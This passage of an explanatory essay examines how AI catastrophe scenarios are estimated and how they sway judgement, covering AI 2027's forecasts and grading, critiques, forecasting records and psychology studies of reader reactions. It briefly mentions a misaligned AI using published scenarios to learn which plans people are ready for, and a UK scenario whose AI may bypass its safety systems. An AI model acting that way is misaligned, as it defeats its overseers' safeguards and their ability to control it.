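Someone who has spent weeks writing a story about the end of the world may come to think it likely. Underwriters who didn't help write it can assess it sceptically and assign it a frequency close to zero, so the method could calm excessive fears as well as uncover neglected risks.

It works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If they are just as anxious, a single inflated estimate could push the total past a "red line", the level at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. This is most likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates dilute the error.

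#### Why the stories should be detailed

The paper also asks for "thick" stories, which explain what caused each event and include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss. In its example, a terrorist gets an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. If AI companies had monitored their systems for such requests, security agencies could have stepped in before the attack. Underwriters could price the scenario with and without that monitoring, and a government could compare the difference with what the monitoring costs.

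Detail makes the damage easier to estimate, but under the conjunction rule it also makes the event less probable. The chance of a radioactive bomb at one Atlanta street corner at 11 a.m. on one Tuesday is tiny. A government wants the chance of such a bomb in any large American city, for which the street corner is only an example. The probability therefore depends on how wide a class of events each scenario represents, and that choice could easily change it a thousandfold. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details matter for the estimate. The terrorism exercise avoids the problem because insurers estimate only losses, so it is a good precedent for estimating the damage from an invented event but not its likelihood.

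The simplified model also treats catastrophes as memoryless, meaning that an attack today doesn't make one tomorrow more likely. Real attacks often cluster after someone finds a new weakness, and damage to a power grid spreads to financial markets. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that better models could include such links. A harder problem is that publishing the stories could give attackers ideas, or show a misaligned AI which plans people are ready for. They suggest keeping some stories private, but then outsiders couldn't check the estimates based on them.

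### Stories with scores

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses a much simpler method. It gives each scenario a short example story, a score from 1 to 10 for how likely it is, and another for how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. Martin acknowledges that the scores are based on intuition and are meant to show which scenarios deserve more research.

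Martin rates wars involving AI as moderately plausible and highly severe, and stable global totalitarianism as less plausible but also severe. The category closest to institutional collapse is "decay", in which society becomes fragile without a single decisive disaster. Martin considers decay highly plausible but less likely to end in an existential catastrophe. In one decay story, hackers backed by a rogue state attack a country's financial system with a virus that spreads through connected AI systems, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money.

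Underwriters' estimates would be probabilities, which, unlike a score of 8, can be multiplied along a chain of events, added together or checked later against what happens. Underwriters would also be sceptical outsiders, whereas in Martin's method the same source produces both the stories and the scores. The score is easy to misapply, too. The virus story includes a rogue state and a flaw in chip design, so it must be much less likely than decay in general, but a reader may remember it as the "highly plausible" one.

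The 2019 survey of researchers that Martin builds on did ask for probabilities. It named five scenarios, but the median respondent gave 20% to "Other", so even specialists thought a substantial part of the risk came from scenarios the survey hadn't named. Their median confidence in these answers was 2 out of 7.

Numerical answers also depend heavily on the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Full automation also requires employers to use the machines, which explains some of the 69-year gap. But even rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts of "institutional collapse" would be at least as sensitive to wording, so forecasters would need to know which institution, which service and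 how long it had to be out of action.

### What happened to the dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives dates for many of its events, so people can compare it with what happened. That comparison has to start with the team's forecast. The team's modal year was 2027, but even the most likely year can be quite unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the event has only a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

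The team's own dates were similarly spread out. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The model behind the story gave a median of December 2028, while co-author Eli Lifland's personal median was 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

At the end of 2025, the group published a new model that forecast fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian, presented this as a postponement of the end of the world. But it also quotes an X post in which Kokotajlo wrote that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and were now a little later still.

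The forecast dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at programming faster than the team expected.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

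The November change relies on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. But METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so AI's contribution could be anything from about 1.2 to 2.5. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the new forecast, agrees with its direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. It also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

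The team deserves credit for publishing its changes of mind in both directions. But forecasts that move by several years within twelve months are too unstable for a government to plan around a single date. Since August, the team has also based its forecasts on the assumption that only technical limits slow AI down. The chance that a milestone arrives by a given date is therefore lower than the forecasts imply, by an amount that depends on how likely governments or companies are to intervene.

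### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) turns each measurable prediction into a pace, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario. The overall pace for 2025 was about 65%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached roughly $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model got 74.5%.

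The 65% depends partly on the group's decision to average within each category first. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which mostly kept pace. The group also found a mistake in a graph it had published of the length of programming tasks AI can complete. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as a corrected curve from the same model. The AI Futures Project also thinks it may have been too harsh in grading its forecast of how much AI speeds up research, because it had since lowered its estimate of the starting point.

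By August 2026 the overall grade had risen to 70–90%. Lifland and colleagues had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two grades cover different sets of predictions. Kokotajlo uses the grade to make new forecasts. At 75% of the story's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This assumes that real progress stays at the same fraction of the story's pace, even though that pace rises sharply in 2027.

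### Two objections

*The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* describes a critique, by a writer known as titotal, of the model behind the forecast's dates. An important part of the critique concerned the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The model allowed each doubling of this length to take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take about 33 months, instead of 50 at a constant rate, and the curve reaches infinity after 50 months. titotal objected that the team hadn't justified the 10% figure or allowed for uncertainty about it, although it greatly affects the date.

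The team has since conceded much of this. In its August 2026 update, it acknowledges that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings speed up, and that the answer can lead to "vastly different predictions". It now prefers to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled programmers' speed at the leading companies, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. By these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

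This method also depends on uncertain inputs. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives a date of spring 2029. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on task length, speed-up and company revenue, gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the update admits that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

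Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, objected that the scenario doesn't work as a forecast without probabilities for its steps. He gave each of eight conditions that the story needs a 5% chance, which multiplies to about 1 in 26 billion. This assumes the conditions are independent, so that each still has a 5% chance after the others have come true. That is implausible because, for instance, AI is more likely to speed up research once it has automated programming. If the first condition had a 5% chance and each of the other seven had an 80% chance given the ones before, the result would be about 1%, roughly 270 million times higher.

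In the interview with Sun, Kokotajlo accepts that every added claim makes a scenario less likely, and says the chance that events will follow *AI 2027* exactly is "extremely small". Kokotajlo replies that the scenario is one branch of a tree of possible futures, and that what really happens will probably resemble it in many ways. This answers Marcus's multiplication well, but it makes the scenario harder to test, because nobody has defined how close the resemblance has to be to count. Few other branches have been written so far. The team's contest for other scenarios attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

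### How other forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress, although many critics of *AI 2027* had expected that scenario to prove far too fast. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

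Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

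Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

These misses aren't independent, however. In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often assumed progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. A single wrong guess about the trend can account for errors on many different questions. The results show that scepticism about AI's abilities did badly in this period, but they are weaker evidence that forecasters will underestimate progress in the next one.

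Older forecasting records are also mixed. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. How good a 48% success rate is depends on how bold the predictions were. In the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra used trends in computing power to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the headline date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, even though most of Cotra's assumptions held up well.

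### Abilities are not collapses

Most of these scores concern test results, revenue and the dates of inventions, and none concerns a government or an economy that stopped working. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters had expected.

The social and political predictions in *AI 2027* have done worse than the technical ones. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", was not. In August, Lifland and colleagues saw no sign that the Chinese government had centralized the country's AI projects or prioritized acquiring computing power for them. Their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. Kokotajlo also recalls that in an early draft California's AI safety bill, SB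 1047, became law, which did not happen. These are only a few cases, but of the predictions checked so far, they are the closest to the part of the scenario where institutions fail.

Suppose a planner in 2025 gave a 30% chance that AI could automate research by 2030, and a 10% chance that a government would then lose control of it. Multiplying these gives 3%. If the planner now raises the 30% to 90% because AI has advanced so quickly, the result rises to 9%, which is a large increase and a good reason to prepare. But the 10% is still a guess, and the planner can't tell from AI's better scores in mathematics whether it should have been 1% or 50%.

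That 10% is a conditional forecast, which is harder to make and to check than an ordinary one. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but conditional questions remain a challenge. Forecasters can check the planner's 10% only if AI does automate research, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether 10% was right. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose probabilities people can trust.

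Smaller failures happen more often than collapses, so forecasters could build a track record by predicting them. They could predict, for example, how many benefits offices will suffer a faulty software update in the next year, and how many of those will still be paying benefits a week later. That record would test the assumptions about backups, staff and recovery on which most collapse scenarios depend, though it would not show how likely a whole government is to fail.

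## How reading a scenario changes a person's judgement of risk

A planner who has just read a story in which a government loses control of AI may judge that outcome more likely than before, even if the story contains no new evidence. Psychologists have studied this kind of shift since the 1970s, mostly on topics other than AI. Researchers have more recently examined how AI stories, headlines and talks affect people's views, in a smaller number of studies. The shift can be reasonable, because a story can point out a danger the reader had overlooked.

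### Why a detailed crisis can seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

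*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an example of the conjunction fallacy in which forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations than to the break alone. An invasion gives the superpowers a reason to break off relations, and the break is hard to picture without one. The Zendesk default in Citrini's memo may affect readers in the same way, by giving them a reason for the market crash.

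Each analyst in Istanbul saw only one of the two questions, so no individual analyst gave contradictory answers. Readers of AI scenarios are in a similar position, because they usually read the detailed story without first estimating how likely the outcome is by itself.

In the best-known version of the experiment, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Other researchers have reproduced this result many times, and Sides and colleagues (2002) still found the fallacy when people bet money on their answers.

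The size of the effect depends heavily on the wording. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% did. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), who ran joint experiments to settle a disagreement about the conjunction fallacy, found that asking for numbers of people instead of percentages didn't always remove it. There is good evidence that the fallacy exists, but the threefold gap in Istanbul can't reliably predict how much a modern AI scenario would inflate anyone's estimate.

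### Imagining, listing and getting absorbed

Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did, though they had learned nothing about how anyone would vote. A second experiment, on a college football team's coming season, found the same pattern.

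Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) showed that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if it is hard to imagine. They told students about an invented disease supposedly spreading on campus. For some students the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and for others they were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Students who tried to imagine having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who only read about them.

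Koehler's 1991 review of many studies found that imagining or explaining an outcome made people more confident that it would happen. Most of the studies were small laboratory experiments done before researchers routinely registered their hypotheses in advance, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

If the same holds for AI, a scenario that is hard to imagine could lower a reader's estimate of the risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that people dismiss *AI 2027* as unrealistic because they underestimate exponential growth. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on readers of *AI 2027*. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* makes the opposite point about people who already find such stories vivid. The scholar says superintelligence is easy to talk about because writers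 have produced wonderful stories about it, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

#### Naming the ways something could happen

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed support theory to explain why estimates depend on how someone describes an event. People weigh the support that comes to mind for a description, s(A), against the support for its alternative, s(B):

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

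Listing the ways an event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, usually brings to mind more reasons to expect it. In a study by Tversky and Koehler, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%. When the researchers asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

Suppose a reader can think of 10 units of support for "institutional collapse" and 90 for its absence, and so judges the probability of collapse to be 10%. If a report then names bank failures, blackouts and coups, and the support for collapse rises to 20, the judged probability becomes 20/110, or about 18%. The list may correct an oversight or give too much weight to remote possibilities, so neither figure is necessarily right.

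Unpacking a category into examples can lower estimates of its probability as well as raise them. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that estimates could fall when the examples were untypical, apparently because people then judged the whole category by them. A report that illustrated collapse only with armed robots might make readers less worried about collapse in general, including its less dramatic forms.

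Scenarios can distort experts' judgement too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded specialists, who generally made better forecasts, were the most prone to this because they could find something plausible in nearly every story.

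#### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000) studied transportation, their term for the feeling of being absorbed in a story. In several of their experiments, people read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, for example their beliefs about how dangerous malls are and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. More absorbed readers also noticed fewer things in the text that seemed false. Whether the experimenters presented the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

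A label such as Citrini's "a scenario, not a prediction" may therefore protect readers less than its author hopes. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of controlling it, so people who already feared malls may have found the story more gripping. Stories also have a modest average effect on beliefs. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled 37 comparisons of people who read or watched a story with people who didn't, and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it. That accounts for about 3% of the variation in those beliefs.

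### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superintelligence. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought before and after.

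The question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the companies does much to impede them. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%. This was a shift of only one range, because people chose from seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

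People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, but the group was small and only two lowered theirs, so this doesn't establish that experts became less worried. The survey also asked about prior knowledge after the event, so people surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known only "a little". That would make the pattern look stronger than it was.

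The study had no control group. Some people might have given higher answers after any hour spent thinking about AI. Others might have done so because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high number and could guess what was expected, though anonymous answers made this less likely. Attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and their starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If some of those 40 left because they were unconvinced, the average change is too high.

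Soares also has a stake in the result because he co-wrote both the book and the study and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this risk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their data are good evidence that people who stayed to the end tended to leave more worried than they came, but weaker evidence about the effect of reading a scenario, since the event was mainly an argument followed by a debate.

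### What a packet of articles changed

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou and three colleagues (2026) ran a study that comes closer to ordinary reading. They gave each of 815 Americans one of five packets of articles and questioned them before and after. Four packets were neutral explanations of AI, with or without language that made it sound human. The fifth, called "Doomsday", went to 97 people and contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks.

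After reading, those 97 readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for this change, which means the data are about that many times more likely if views changed than if they didn't. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

Reading the packet did not make readers' views more negative on every question. The evidence favoured little or no change in how far they blamed users or developers for harm, or in their overall view of whether AI would replace human workers. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the subject closest to most collapse scenarios. Readers can apparently come to think that AI is bad for society without accepting the particular chain of events the writer had in mind.

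The finding about AI's effect on society is the most reliable, because readers answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the questions changed after reading, and everyone got them in the same order. Some of the apparent loss of confidence in testing could therefore come from harder questions. The study compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, although it could have used the neutral packets as a control. It was designed to test the effect of humanlike language, which made little or no difference to readers' views. The articles' claims about AI seem to have mattered more.

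Specialists are harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of AI in the near future. Another was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid account had no more effect than the news article.

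Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.85 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Respondents' comments suggest why some resisted. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending a trend line into the future. They were judging the method as well as the story, which newcomers are less equipped to do.

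### Being shown a failure or having to imagine one

In most studies, people read a finished story. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, compared finished stories with ones that left out the ending. They randomly assigned 960 Americans to one of 24 everyday situations involving an invented chatbot called Waso. Half the participants also read how Waso failed, and the other half had to say what could go wrong.

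In one situation, someone asks Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. In the version with a failure, the recipe includes a cereal that contains nuts. In another situation, someone preparing a trivia quiz asks for African countries that begin with K, and Waso leaves out Kenya. Both are failures of common sense, but the recipe made people think of injury and the quiz made them think of false beliefs. Within each situation, people named similar consequences whether or not they had read about a failure.

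The setting apparently had much of the effect that a plot would otherwise have. Before reading about Waso, participants mostly mentioned harms to society, such as lost jobs. Afterwards they also mentioned money, physical safety and civil liberties. The concrete setting helped people notice kinds of harm they hadn't mentioned before, which is an advantage of scenarios that is unrelated to probability.

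The study provides less evidence about how likely people thought the harms were. Most participants considered them likely, but those who had to imagine a failure rated one they had made up, so the two groups rated different events. In an earlier survey, people asked about risks in general terms thought most of them unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that the concrete situations in their study explain the difference. That may be right, but the surveys also asked different people about different risks. With about 20 participants for each version of each situation, the comparison is mainly descriptive.

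Participants tended to rate bodily harm as less likely than other harms, perhaps because serious harm is rarer. Someone who readily believes that Waso could ruin a dinner may not believe that AI could bring down a government.

### Stories about the reader's own life

A published scenario describes a bank failure or power cut that happens to other people. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to help people write about how a crisis would affect them. Participants first described their own circumstances. The system then drafted the start of an event in their life and, as they wrote, offered short continuations they could accept or ignore.

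The two trials concerned American science funding and the security of satellites, not the risks of AI. In the first, participants wrote for about six minutes about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily life. Each trial had two control groups. One read an expert's story about the same issue, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

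| | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt, compared with reading a story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close it felt, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with reading a story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (could be chance) | +0.67 |

The figures are in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means that, about 60% of the time, a random person who wrote their own story would feel closer to the issue than a random person who read one. With no effect, this would be 50%.

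The issue felt closer by nearly the same amount in both trials, but support for policy rose much more in the satellite trial. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this, because satellite security divides people less by party. They also used a longer and more sensitive set of questions in the second trial, which may explain some of the gap. In the science trial, support rose among people who knew little about the issue and hardly changed among the rest. The Harvard audience showed a similar pattern, possibly because newcomers have heard fewer of the arguments and have weaker opinions.

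The trials also complicate Green and Brock's account. Personal stories seemed to change attitudes mainly by making the issue feel relevant, while being absorbed in the story added comparatively little. This finding is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned people to feel that an issue was relevant to them.

A personalised story about AI and the reader's own job might well have a stronger effect than Citrini's memo. But the trials measured how close the threat felt and whether people supported policies against it, not how likely they thought it was. Someone can feel that a satellite attack would upend their life, and want the government to spend more on preventing it, while still thinking it very unlikely.

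People who want to mobilise the public therefore have a reason to prefer familiar harms. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest that reminders of death make people defensive. The theory behind that explanation is in doubt, because about twenty laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project tried to reproduce one of its central findings and failed. Their other explanation, that most people can't connect extinction with their own lives, fits the results of the satellite trial better.

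### How the British public reacted to official scenarios

Most of these studies used a short text, but the British government had members of the public discuss whole scenarios at length. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how a research company brought together 32 people in three places for one workshop in person and another online. The participants discussed the first set of scenarios, from 2023, which GO-Science has since replaced.

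Participants' favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, in which the technology falls short and investors leave. One participant said the other scenarios were "more gloomy", while in this one "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some were content to waste money on AI if that meant avoiding the risks.

Participants regarded the scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce, including its public backlash, as inevitable. They couldn't see how the economy would grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend, a problem that economists would argue over in 2026. They thought Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which anyone can use a powerful but unreliable system, was largely plausible and already partly under way. They thought AI 'Wild West', with its wave of fraud, was somewhat plausible if the government regulated badly. They were divided on Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the scenario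 about which they expressed fear most openly.

The scenario's wording may have contributed to that fear. In the main summary, one system may have become impossible to evaluate fully. In the summary printed beside the participants' views, it may be able to bypass its safety systems. One participant worried about an AI that would "get smarter than you and can bypass security". If participants saw the second version, they were reacting to a more frightening scenario than the one most readers of the report will remember.

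Facilitators repeatedly reminded participants that the scenarios deliberately left out new government policy, which was why none of the scenarios was very positive. Participants still found risks easier to imagine than benefits. GO-Science says the design of the scenarios probably contributed to this, but participants had also voiced more concern than excitement before seeing the scenarios. The workshops had only 32 participants and collected no numerical estimates before and after, so they can show what people noticed and feared, but not how much the scenarios changed their views.

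### Do doom stories distract from present harms?

Critics often complain that catastrophe scenarios draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises.

The complaint contains several claims, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions two of them. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the second is that hype and investment take attention from present harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and a company that attracts more money may also attract more scrutiny of the harm it does now.

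Researchers can more easily test whether individual readers become distracted. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

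The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the complaint were right about individuals, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Here are the changes among people who saw the existential headlines, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
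|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. The rise of 0.18 remained significant after the same correction, so the clearest effect on immediate harms was in the opposite direction. In all groups, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

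This is good evidence against the simple version of the complaint, in which a reader who starts to worry about extinction stops caring about bias. It doesn't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of headlines. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors must choose how to divide them between advanced models and hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the experiments leave open whether such stories affect institutions' agendas, funding and choice of experts. A survey of readers can't settle that, because the people who set budgets may respond more to lobbying or to each other than to headlines.

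### Whether the new estimate is a better one

The Harvard audience's average estimate rose by six percentage points. Nobody knows the true probability, so we can't tell whether their estimates became more accurate. Kestin and Soares treat people's increased confidence as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. But people can grow more confident in a mistake, as Carroll's subjects might have done if they had spent all day imagining Ford winning.

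The same shift can make an estimate better or worse. Suppose people read a story about a benefits office that can't pay anyone after a faulty software update, and their estimate of the chance that a given office will have such a failure within five years rises from 10% to 30%. Forecasters often score an estimate by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

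| Offices that turn out to fail | Average score at 10% | Average score at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 in 100 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 5 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Suppose a story raises readers' estimate of the share of offices that will fail from 10% to 30%. The new estimate is more accurate than the old one if 25% fail, but less accurate if 5% fail. A study that recorded only the rise could not show whether the story improved readers' judgement.

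Researchers can measure the accuracy of forecasts when the outcomes are known soon enough. Mellers and colleagues (2014) scored thousands of volunteers' forecasts of world events over two years, and found that a short training in probability made the forecasts more accurate. Someone could test scenarios in the same way, by randomly assigning some people to read one and then asking everyone to forecast software failures, layoffs or power cuts over the following year.

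Such a test would probably give different results for different parts of a story. Most forecasters in early 2025 underestimated AI's progress, so readers who raised their expectations of AI's abilities after reading *AI 2027* probably became more accurate. They may also have come to think it more likely that a government would lose control, and events have not yet shown whether that made them more accurate.

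Some errors in forecasts can be detected before the outcome is known. The forecasters in Istanbul were wrong as a group whatever happened in Poland, and so were Tetlock's specialists when their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Researchers could look for the same kind of error in readers of AI scenarios. One group would read a story in which AI research accelerates until governments lose control by 2035, and another would read an equally vivid story in which progress stalls and governments keep control. Each group would then estimate the chance that governments lose control by 2035. If the first group said 40% and the second said 10%, the difference would show how much the estimates depended on which story people happened to read, and at least one group would have to be badly wrong.

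Reading a second scenario that ends differently may weaken the first one's influence on a person's judgement of risk. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people who had explained one outcome became less attached to it after explaining a plausible alternative. A planner can do something similar by writing down an estimate of the risk before reading a scenario, reading another that ends differently, and then estimating in how many of 100 futures the institution fails. If the estimate has changed, the planner should be able to name the fact or causal step that changed it.

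## How scenarios act on markets, governments and AI systems

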